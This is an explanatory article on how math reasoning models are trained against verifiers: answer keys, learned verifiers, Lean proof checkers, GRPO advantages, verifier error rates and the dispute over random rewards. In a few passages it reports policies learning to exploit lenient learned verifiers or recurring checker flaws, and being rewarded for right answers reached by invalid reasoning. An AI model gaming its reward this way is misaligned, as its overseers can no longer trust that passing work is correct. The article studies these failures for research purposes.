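# Sources of ground truth for training mathematical reasoning: answer keys, learned verifiers and formal proof checkers

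## How a model learns from judged solutions

A large language model first learns by predicting text. A model trained on a lot of mathematics can write something that looks like a solution to most textbook problems, but the solution may be wrong. To make correct solutions more likely, developers add a stage in which the model attempts problems, something judges the attempts, and training adjusts the model to produce more of whatever passed. The judgment may rest on a stored answer, another model's assessment, or a program that checks formal proofs. Researchers call such a standard *ground truth*. Despite the name, each standard lets some errors through, and training reinforces mistaken judgments as readily as correct ones.

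The *policy* is the model being trained, which writes the solutions. A *verifier* is a program or model that judges a solution, and its verdict becomes the *reward*, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. When an automatic check supplies the reward, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

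### The training loop

The policy writes several solutions to each problem, for example eight, which differ because it picks each next word partly at random. The verifier marks each solution 1 or 0. An optimiser then changes the policy's parameters slightly, so that the accepted solutions become more probable and, in most methods, the rejected ones less so. The updated policy goes on to the next batch of problems. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained a small model on counting puzzles for 300 steps, with eight puzzles per step and eight solutions per puzzle, for a total of 19,200 solutions.

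In the simplest form of the loop, the reward applies to the whole solution. If a solution has an error in its third line and still passes, training makes that error more likely, along with everything else in the solution.

The policy has to produce a correct solution itself before training can reinforce it, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves. Chaudhry's results are consistent with this. Training raised the share of single attempts that succeeded from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98, and the trained models solved slightly fewer. At least on that task, training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but didn't increase the number it could solve.

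The two broad ways to use the verdicts are *expert iteration* and reinforcement learning. In expert iteration, the trainer keeps only the accepted solutions, trains the policy to imitate them, and repeats the process with new solutions from the improved policy. The method is older than the current wave of reasoning models, and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes a version that keeps solutions with the correct final answer. Reinforcement learning, as the term is usually meant in this field, also uses the rejected solutions, training the policy away from them, and it typically samples new solutions at every step.

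### Where the verdict comes from

An answer key is the cheapest source of ground truth. The developer collects problems with known final answers, and an answer checker (a small rule-based program) extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the stored one. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model must put its answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that the program can find it. This method works only for problems whose answers are short and easy to compare, such as numbers or formulas, and the checker ignores the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi read the evidence as showing that such programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. For example, a crude checker may treat "0.5" as different from "1/2".

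A learned verifier is a model that reads a solution and judges it, with or without a reference answer. A process reward model is a learned verifier that scores each step. Learned verifiers are attractive for harder mathematics because they can grade work that has no final answer to look up, such as a proof in ordinary prose. However, they tend to be too lenient, with exceptions. DeepSeek's team kept them out of the reasoning rewards for R1 because it had seen policies learn to exploit them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a related reason for avoiding a reward model, which is that its noise might overwhelm the signal. The developers could do without one because every problem in their training set had an unambiguous programmatic check.

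Finally, a proof checker can judge the solution. The policy writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker, a program, accepts it only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. A small core of the program, called the kernel, makes this decision. This method needs no answer key, and the proof's style doesn't affect the result. However, someone must first write the theorem in the checker's language, and most mathematics exists only as prose.

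### The group-relative advantage

Most current training of this kind uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or one of its variants. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where, as it happens, the rewards came from a learned verifier and each problem got 64 attempts. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that model and compares each solution with the others in its group:

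A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the solution's reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all solutions to the same problem, and A is the *advantage*. Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the adjustment is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose the verifier accepts two solutions out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each accepted solution gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the verifier had accepted only one, that solution would get +2.65. The table gives other cases, and its last column shows the multiplier on the group's total update. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive this multiplier for 0-or-1 rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* and show that it equals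 the standard deviation.

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted solution | Advantage of each rejected solution | Multiplier on the group's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general rule that if a fraction p of the solutions pass, each accepted solution gets a weight of √((1−p)/p) and each rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). Rarer successes are therefore reinforced more strongly, which is sensible when they are real. But if the verifier accepts a single wrong solution on a problem the policy can hardly solve, that false positive gets the largest weight the formula allows for an individual solution, and no correct solution in the group competes with it. Conversely,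 if the verifier wrongly rejects a correct solution on an easy problem while the other seven pass, that solution gets −2.65.

The push on an individual solution differs from the group's total update, though. A group with one accepted solution moves the policy by a multiplier of 0.33, compared with 0.50 for a group split evenly between accepted and rejected solutions. If the only accepted solution is a false positive, it receives nearly all of the credit, but the update is fairly small.

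When all eight rewards agree, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick calculated from the recorded success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, the chance of eight straight failures is about two in three. The variant in *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, so a lone accepted solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each of two accepted ones gets 0.75, a much narrower gap than with the division.

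### Do the rejected solutions matter?

If training reinforces acceptance, imitating accepted solutions might work nearly as well as more complex methods such as PPO and GRPO, and for a while the evidence suggested that it did. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), expert iteration beat PPO with a similar number of samples. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that training only on accepted solutions was competitive with GRPO. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to its ignoring problems where every attempt failed.

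In Chaudhry's comparison of October 2026, by contrast, GRPO did better than imitation. Both methods used the same puzzles and verifier, and imitation got 27 tuning runs while GRPO got none. On puzzles that the untrained model sometimes solved, GRPO scored 77.8% on the test and imitation scored 66.9%, no better than the model's 67.3% before training. Most of the difference was on hard problems. One likely reason is that most accepted solutions are to easy puzzles. About a third of the puzzles in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted solutions.

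That imitation method sampled its solutions once, from the untrained model. Repeating the cycle three times, as expert iteration does, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Three rounds is still far fewer than GRPO's 300 refreshes, so the experiment cannot separate the value of fresh samples from that of rejected ones. It also covers only one synthetic task and one small model. The older finding may well hold with a stronger policy or more frequent rounds.

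### Error rates and the strength of the signal

Either method inherits the verifier's mistakes. The *false-positive rate*, FPR, is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The *false-negative rate*, FNR, is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two into a single number, which statisticians know as Youden's index:

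J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flips a coin or accepts everything. When J is negative, the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong solutions than of correct ones.

J measures how well the reward separates correct solutions from wrong ones. If the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the solution is correct, a correct solution earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap between them is J. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes what all the solutions have in common, so the policy learns only from this gap. With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, correct solutions earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones earn 0.05, so the reward pushes the policy in the right direction with 85% of the strength a perfect verifier would give.

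This scaling is exact when the method only subtracts the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too, so the gap in advantage becomes J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. In their runs with artificially flipped rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. They conclude that random errors slow learning without changing the final result. However, the analysis in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that a weaker signal both slows learning and worsens the final policy when training includes a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model, as many recipes do.

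### Why hard problems fill up with false positives

FPR and FNR describe how the verifier treats wrong and correct solutions, but a trainer usually wants to know the verifier's *precision*, the share of rewarded solutions that are correct. Precision depends on how often the policy succeeds, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also points out.

The share of rewarded solutions that are correct depends on how often the policy succeeds, as well as on the verifier's error rates. Suppose the verifier has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, and the policy makes 1,000 attempts. If half of the attempts are correct, the verifier passes 450 of the 500 correct solutions and 25 of the 500 wrong ones, so about 95% of the rewarded solutions are correct. On harder problems, where the policy succeeds 2% of the time, the same verifier passes 18 of the 20 correct solutions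 and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only about 27% of the rewarded solutions are correct.

These are also the problems where a solution gets +2.65 for being the only one accepted. With this verifier, that solution is wrong nearly three times in four.

Random errors at these rates do not ruin training. If the policy learned to reproduce exactly the mix of solutions that earned rewards, its share of correct solutions would rise from 2% to 27% in one round, then to 87%, then to 99%. Correct solutions earn a reward 90% of the time and incorrect ones 5% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Real training is much less tidy, but accuracy still rises.

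This calculation assumes that the checker's errors are random, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of code training, points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. A fixed answer checker does the same. Suppose, then, that the 5% FPR comes from one faulty method, which accounts for 5% of the wrong attempts and always passes. The first round still produces 27% correct. But every wrong solution in the new mix now uses the faulty method, so the FPR rises from 5% to 100% and J falls from 0.85 to −0.10. The next round lowers the policy to 25% correct. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the effect of errors that recur, and a worse one for errors that a policy learns to exploit.

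### Three things "correct" can mean

All of these rates depend on how we define a correct solution. Mathematics has at least three possible definitions, and a solution can meet one but fail another.

The weakest standard for judging a solution is whether its final answer is right. A student who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so checking the answer against a key would not reveal the invalid method.

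A stricter target is *valid reasoning*, where every step has to follow. By that standard the cancelled sixes are a false positive. Such false positives are common. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models answered 117 of 146 olympiad-style problems correctly, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those right answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used an automatic score and found flaws behind 44% to 63% of three small models' right answers to school-level word problems, though such scores can be wrong. Flawed reasoning also seems to be worst on problems the policy rarely solves, where it does most harm because GRPO reinforces those successes most strongly. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), a model grading right answers rated the reasoning lower on such problems, and the reasoning there stayed poor as training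 went on.

Many problems have no final answer and ask for *a proof of the intended statement*. A proof checker can settle whether the steps are valid, but Gupta and Joshi stress that it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. That statement may not match the original problem. If a translator mistakenly writes contradictory assumptions, such as x > 1 and x < 0, any conclusion follows from them, and a two-line proof will pass. Lean is correct to accept that proof, but it is a false positive for a trainer who wanted the original problem solved.

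## Answer-key datasets: how they are built and where they mislead

Most open reasoning models learn mathematics from an answer key, so what they can learn depends on which problems the key covers. A problem is useful only if its stored answer is correct, a program can compare that answer with the model's, and the model solves the problem some of the time but not always. Much of the work of building a dataset is discarding problems that fail one of these conditions.

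### Collecting the problems

The two best-known datasets, GSM8K and MATH, are older than this kind of training. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems written by paid workers. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve and has a number as its answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving with the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 harder problems from American school competitions. Researchers now use both datasets mostly as tests, and MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH test problems, became a standard benchmark for experiments in 2025.

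Later builders collected problems from the web or pooled existing datasets. The DAPO team gathered 17,000 competition problems and made every answer an integer. If the original answer was an expression such as 3 + 2√5, a model rewrote the question to state that the answer has the form a + b√c and ask for a + b + c. The stored answer is then 10, which a program can easily compare. But the rewriting loses information, because a solution that wrongly arrives at 2 + 3√5 also gives 10.

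*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) pools existing datasets and keeps only problems that have a single checkable closed-form answer and are not multiple-choice. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) selects problems mainly for difficulty. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenMathReasoning, which draws on the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Principia Collection, a set of synthetic problems.

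| Set | Year | Problems | Origin | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | 8,500 | Paid writers | Number |
| MATH | 2021 | 12,500 | School competitions | Number or short expression |
| DAPO's set | 2025 | 17,000 | Competition websites | Integer |
| DeepMath-103K | 2025 | 103,000 | Existing collections | Number or short expression |
| Big-Math | 2025 | 251,000 | Existing collections | Number or short expression |
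| OpenMathReasoning | 2025 | 540,000 | Online forums | Number or short expression |
| Principia Collection | 2026 | 248,000 | Synthetic | Equation, set, matrix and similar |

Pooling brings in duplicates, because the same competition problem circulates on many websites with slightly different wording. A duplicate gets extra weight in training, and a copy of a test problem in the training data inflates the test score. Exact text matching catches only verbatim copies, so Big-Math and DeepMath also compared problems by meaning. A model turns each problem into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two problems with similar embeddings are probably versions of the same one.

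This cleaning removes test problems only from the reinforcement learning data, so the model may already have been trained on them during pretraining.

### What the filters leave out

Dataset builders usually remove proofs first, because they have no final answer to compare. They also remove questions with many acceptable answers. If a problem asks for a prime larger than 100 and the key lists 101, the checker will reject 103. Multiple-choice questions cause the opposite problem, because the checker accepts lucky guesses. With four options, a policy that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so about 90% of groups of eight sampled solutions would contain at least one that passes.

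Dataset builders rewrite some of these problems instead of discarding them. The Big-Math team turned about 47,000 multiple-choice questions into questions without options, and Moshkov and colleagues converted proof problems into problems with a definite answer. For example, a problem asking for a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² might become a question about the sum of the first 50, which is 2,500. The policy can get this answer by noticing the pattern 1, 4, 9, 16, without giving the proof that the original problem required.

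Multiple-choice options also help strong models that do more than guess. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from questions in SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. OpenAI's o3 then scored 62.9%, down from 69.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 55.6%, down from 69.3%. Some drop is natural because producing an answer is harder than picking one, but in an example from the paper, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options. Without them, it made a false assumption and missed a valid case.

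Because of this filtering, widely used training sets consist largely of problems with numbers or other short answers. Problems in the Principia Collection instead have equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions as answers. Training on them required a strong model as the verifier, because rule-based checkers handle such answers poorly. The training raised the average scores of four models by 7 to 18 points on problems of this type. Scores also rose on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are all integers. Any reinforcement learning might have produced part of these gains, but the trained models also beat others that started from the same base models and used different data. The usual filters therefore probably discard some useful training problems.

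### Difficulty and the exhaustion of a dataset

Even with a correct key, GRPO learns nothing from a unanimous group. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight contains both verdicts with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.95, and 8% when p is 0.99. A problem that was useful almost every time at the start of training is therefore rarely useful once the policy solves it 99% of the time. Datasets become less useful as models improve, and GSM8K is now of almost no use for training any but the smallest models.

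Developers need an estimate of difficulty to match problems to a policy. Big-Math includes a record of how often a small Llama model solved each problem, but a stronger policy needs a new estimate. DAPO keeps the selection current by discarding groups of solutions that are all correct or all wrong during training, but this means the policy generates many solutions that contribute nothing. Moving to much harder problems doesn't solve this, because it replaces groups that are all correct with groups that are all wrong.

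### Synthetic problems and their answers

Developers can also generate new problems, and the safest way to obtain the answers is to compute them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, wrote a program that combines integers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of up to 20 steps. The program also computes each expression's value, so the key has no human errors. A model could not have memorised the problems either, but the set covers only arithmetic. Many answers were long decimals that the model being trained almost never matched exactly, so the team had to replace the usual 0-or-1 reward with a score for closeness.

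Problems written by a model can cover far more mathematics, but a model usually has to supply the answers too. A common safeguard is to keep only problems on which several solutions agree. The DeepMath team did this with collected problems, requiring three solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to reach the same answer. This filters out occasional errors, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. It also tends to remove the hardest problems, because a good model's attempts at those give different answers.

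### Errors in the key

The GSM8K team estimated that fewer than 2% of its problems contained serious errors. The best evidence on a more recent set, DeepScaleR, comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). DeepScaleR has about 40,000 competition problems, and Zhu and Kang examined some on which a model's answer had disagreed with the key. Earlier work had treated all of these model answers as wrong, but in a first sample of 20, eight were right.

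Zhu and Kang then rechecked the whole collection with OpenAI's GPT-5 models and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the problems because the supposedly wrong answer appeared to be right. In 9.0% of the collection, the key was incomplete, typically listing only one of several valid answers. The other removals came from comparisons that treated two forms of the same answer as different.

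These percentages overstate the error rate of DeepScaleR as a whole, because a faulty key is most likely to show up where a model disagrees with it. The collection held about 15,300 of DeepScaleR's problems, so 9.0% is roughly 1,400 problems, or 3% to 4% of the full dataset. Any problems where the model and the key gave the same wrong answer would add to this figure.

### Training on wrong answers

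After the removals, Zhu and Kang had 12,769 problems with wrong stored answers. Each wrong answer had been produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, which was also the model they then trained on mixtures of correct and wrong answers. With 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with a clean key, and the gap grew steadily to 9.8 points when all the answers were wrong.

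The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the clean one, because the policy already tended to make the mistakes in the wrong key. The model trained on wrong answers still did slightly better than the untrained one on single attempts, but it scored up to 6.1 points lower when both had several attempts per problem.

Changing the training algorithm didn't help. With half the answers in the key wrong, five alternatives to GRPO finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with a clean key. One of them corrects the rewards for a known error rate, but it failed even when given the true rate. Its correction assumes that errors are random, and these errors depended on which answers the policy tended to give.

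Only better labels made a difference, but the direct test of repairing a key comes from a different task, translating questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 human-labelled examples by hand, and five models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than when trained on the original. For mathematics, they compared wrong keys with clean ones but didn't repair a key with naturally occurring errors.

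Other kinds of wrong label seem less harmful. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) changed stored answers at random, for example by adding or subtracting a small number. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers wrong, but with 90% wrong it did worse than training on a single problem with a correct answer.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates wrong labels that the policy's attempts can reach from those they can't, which may explain the difference. If no attempt matches the stored answer, the whole group gets 0 and the problem is merely wasted, but a label that matches a common mistake rewards that mistake repeatedly. The paper also proposes refining the labels during training, which could become an alternative to checking them beforehand.

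Random labels can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A solution that matches such a label is nearly always wrong. If it were the only solution accepted in a group of 16, it would get an advantage of +3.87, which may have caused the drop in accuracy.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

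Even a perfect answer key checks only a solution's final answer. Suppose the task is to find the largest product of two non-negative numbers that add up to 10. A policy might generate the argument that the two numbers are interchangeable, so they must be equal, which makes each of them 5 and the product 25. The answer is right, but the argument is invalid, because it would also give 25 as the smallest product, which is actually 0. If a dataset has many problems where setting the numbers equal happens to give the right answer, training reinforces that habit, because the reward is the same as for a valid argument.

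In the human grading described earlier, such cases made up about half of the right answers to olympiad-style problems. A model can also get an answer from memory, and checking only the final answer can't distinguish this from working the problem out. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, and it produced the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Sometimes Qwen reproduced the missing part of the question before writing out a coherent solution.

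### The dispute over random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., June 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could improve without an answer key. GRPO training with each reward decided by a coin flip raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for rewards from the true key. Rewarding any solution that contained a boxed answer raised it by 13.8 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from such rewards or got worse.

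A coin flip has a J of 0, so something other than the information in the reward must have raised the score. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

GRPO uses clipping to limit how much credit an update gives for changing the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word), typically to a change of 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.05 reaches the upper limit at 0.06. A token with probability 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the upper limit never affects that token. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards are random.

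One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it also predicted the output, often accurately. During training with spurious rewards, the share of solutions with code rose from 65% to over 90%, and these solutions were right more often than those in plain prose. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, which suggests that much of the gain was available without training. When the experimenters turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision emphasizes clipping more than the first version did.

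Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. A small bias in a constant direction can still outweigh larger random updates that cancel out, so this comparison isn't decisive. Their training results are a stronger objection, because random rewards often helped without clipping and could hurt with it, the reverse of what Shao's team found.

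**Contamination.** Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Its rate was zero on a benchmark released after the model. On this account, training with random rewards helps the model adopt the expected answer format and recall solutions it has already seen.

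To test this, they trained the same model on their newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. But these long calculations differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Chen and colleagues also saw no meaningful gain when they trained this model with random rewards on past AIME problems, which were old enough for the model to have seen. The difficulty of the problems could explain why random rewards failed in both experiments.

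The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which wraps each problem in conversation markers, reduced the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the accuracy the model had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

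Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already mostly right. Suppose n of the G solutions in a group are correct. With a perfect verifier, the advantages of the correct solutions (reward minus the group mean, before division by the standard deviation) would add up to n(G − n)/G. That sum averages zero when rewards are coin flips, so the expected loss is this whole amount. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 with eight correct solutions and 1.75 with fourteen.

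This helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve, since the average push towards correct solutions is still zero. The formula also gives a loss of 1.75 when only two solutions are correct. In a supporting experiment, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of training with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen model did not make similar gains. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 had some exposure to MATH-500.

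Newer evidence suggests that neither contamination nor accuracy fully explains why random rewards can improve a model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo-2 saved during its original training on newly generated word problems. One version started at only 13.5% accuracy and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards. The gain came from four of its eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But the effect was erratic. Across twelve versions from the later stage of OLMo-2's training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

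Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later version on the same two sets of solutions, with the same coin flips. The later version gained 13.7 points with one set and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6. The quality of the solutions can't explain that difference.

Another test used random tokens in place of the questions but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Training can probably bring out a way of answering that the model has already learned, even when neither the question nor the reward contains useful information. This fits the idea that training amplifies existing habits, but it doesn't show whether clipping causes the amplification. Familiarity with this type of problem may also matter, since the later stage of OLMo-2's training included more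 task-focused data.

The experiments differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping, and Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and contamination casts particular doubt on Qwen2.5-Math's results on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers include a run with random rewards, test more than one family of models, and use benchmarks newer than the model. Without these checks, a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the answer key.

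## Comparing an answer with the key

Even with a correct key, a program has to check whether the policy's answer means the same as the stored one. A simple checker compares the two as strings, while a more elaborate one also converts both to decimals or runs them through an algebra system.

### The stages of an answer checker

The key might give one half as `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics. The policy may write the same number as `\dfrac{1}{2}`, 1/2, 0.5 or 2/4.

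The checker first has to find the answer in a solution that may run to thousands of words. It usually searches for the last boxed expression, or for a phrase such as "the answer is". If the policy puts its answer anywhere else, the checker finds nothing or picks up a number from the working. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from the Tülu 3 project that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

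Normalisation then removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and the "d" in `\dfrac`, which only makes the fraction larger on the page. A normaliser may also delete units so that "5 cm" matches a stored 5, but then "5 km" matches too.

The checker then compares the two strings. `\dfrac{1}{2}` now passes, but 1/2 passes only if the normaliser rewrites slashes as LaTeX fractions, and 0.5 fails without a special rule for it.

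A numeric comparison treats 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as the same answer because they have the same value. It needs a tolerance, since 1/3 has no finite decimal form. With a relative tolerance of 0.01%, 0.33333 matches 1/3 but 0.333 does not.

Answers with variables need a symbolic comparison. SymPy, an algebra library for Python, can subtract one answer from the other and test whether the difference simplifies to zero, so (x + 1)² matches x² + 2x + 1. But SymPy must first parse both answers correctly. Aggarwal and colleagues give an example where it failed to match −4in with the key's −4ni, because the symbols were in a different order and the key's i was in upright type.

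Intervals and sets are hard to compare at every stage. If the key has (1, 3] and the policy writes 1 < x ≤ 3, the strings differ and neither answer has a single decimal value. The symbolic stage would have to recognise that the interval and the inequality describe the same numbers. The notation is also ambiguous, because (1, 3) can mean an open interval or a point in the plane. Order matters for points but not for sets, so {1, 2} should match {2, 1}, but (1, 2) shouldn't match (2, 1) if they are points. A string comparison wrongly rejects the reordered set, and a checker that sorts every list wrongly accepts the reversed point.

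### How often checkers reject equivalent answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers on 4,990 correct answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning. Because every answer was correct, any rejection was a false negative, and no human judge was needed. Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of work, and the fourth was a cascade that tries string, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn.

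| Checker | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| String, numeric and symbolic cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |

The middle column gives Xin's published range, and the last column is derived from the detailed results. The string normaliser's 95.2% would be lower if it included sets and unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Those forms are outside the normaliser's stated scope, and it rejected all 2,696 of them. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a paper that names the library but not the configuration leaves out much of what determined its rewards.

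Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same answer followed by a full stop or a line break. The 93.0% is partly due to the make-up of the test, because about half of all the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of those rewrites, about the same as the 37.5% it rejected for sets. These failures may matter less in training, since a policy that boxes its answer will usually put the full stop outside the box.

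The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, including all the sets and unreduced fractions. If the training code scores a crash as 0, each of these unjudged rewrites becomes a false negative.

The cascade also accepted wrong answers. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, the cascade rejected every altered answer if the stored number was below 10,000 and accepted every one if it was 10,000 or more. This happens because the cascade allows a relative error of 0.01%, and an error of one is within that tolerance once the stored number reaches 10,000. For example, if the answer to a counting problem is 12,870, a policy that misses one case and answers 12,869 gets full reward. The other three checkers rejected all the altered answers, and AIME problems are unaffected because their answers never exceed 999.

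### Adding a model that compares answers

A more flexible approach is to give a language model the key and the policy's answer and ask whether the two match. This is easier than judging a solution without a key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with rule-based checkers, first on fixed answers and then as sources of reward in training.

The first comparison used 8,000 model solutions to problems from four training sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. On solutions from a strong reasoning model, the rule-based checkers had a *precision* of at least 99%, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their *recall*, the share of correct answers they accept, averaged 86% for a simple string-based checker and 93% for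 Math-Verify.

Recall was lower for answers from stronger models, because they solve harder problems whose answers take more varied forms. Math-Verify's recall was 95% on MATH, 88% on the harder Skywork-OR1 and 47% on a set of general science questions. Rejected answers included 45° where the key had π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key had the binomial coefficient "n choose 4".

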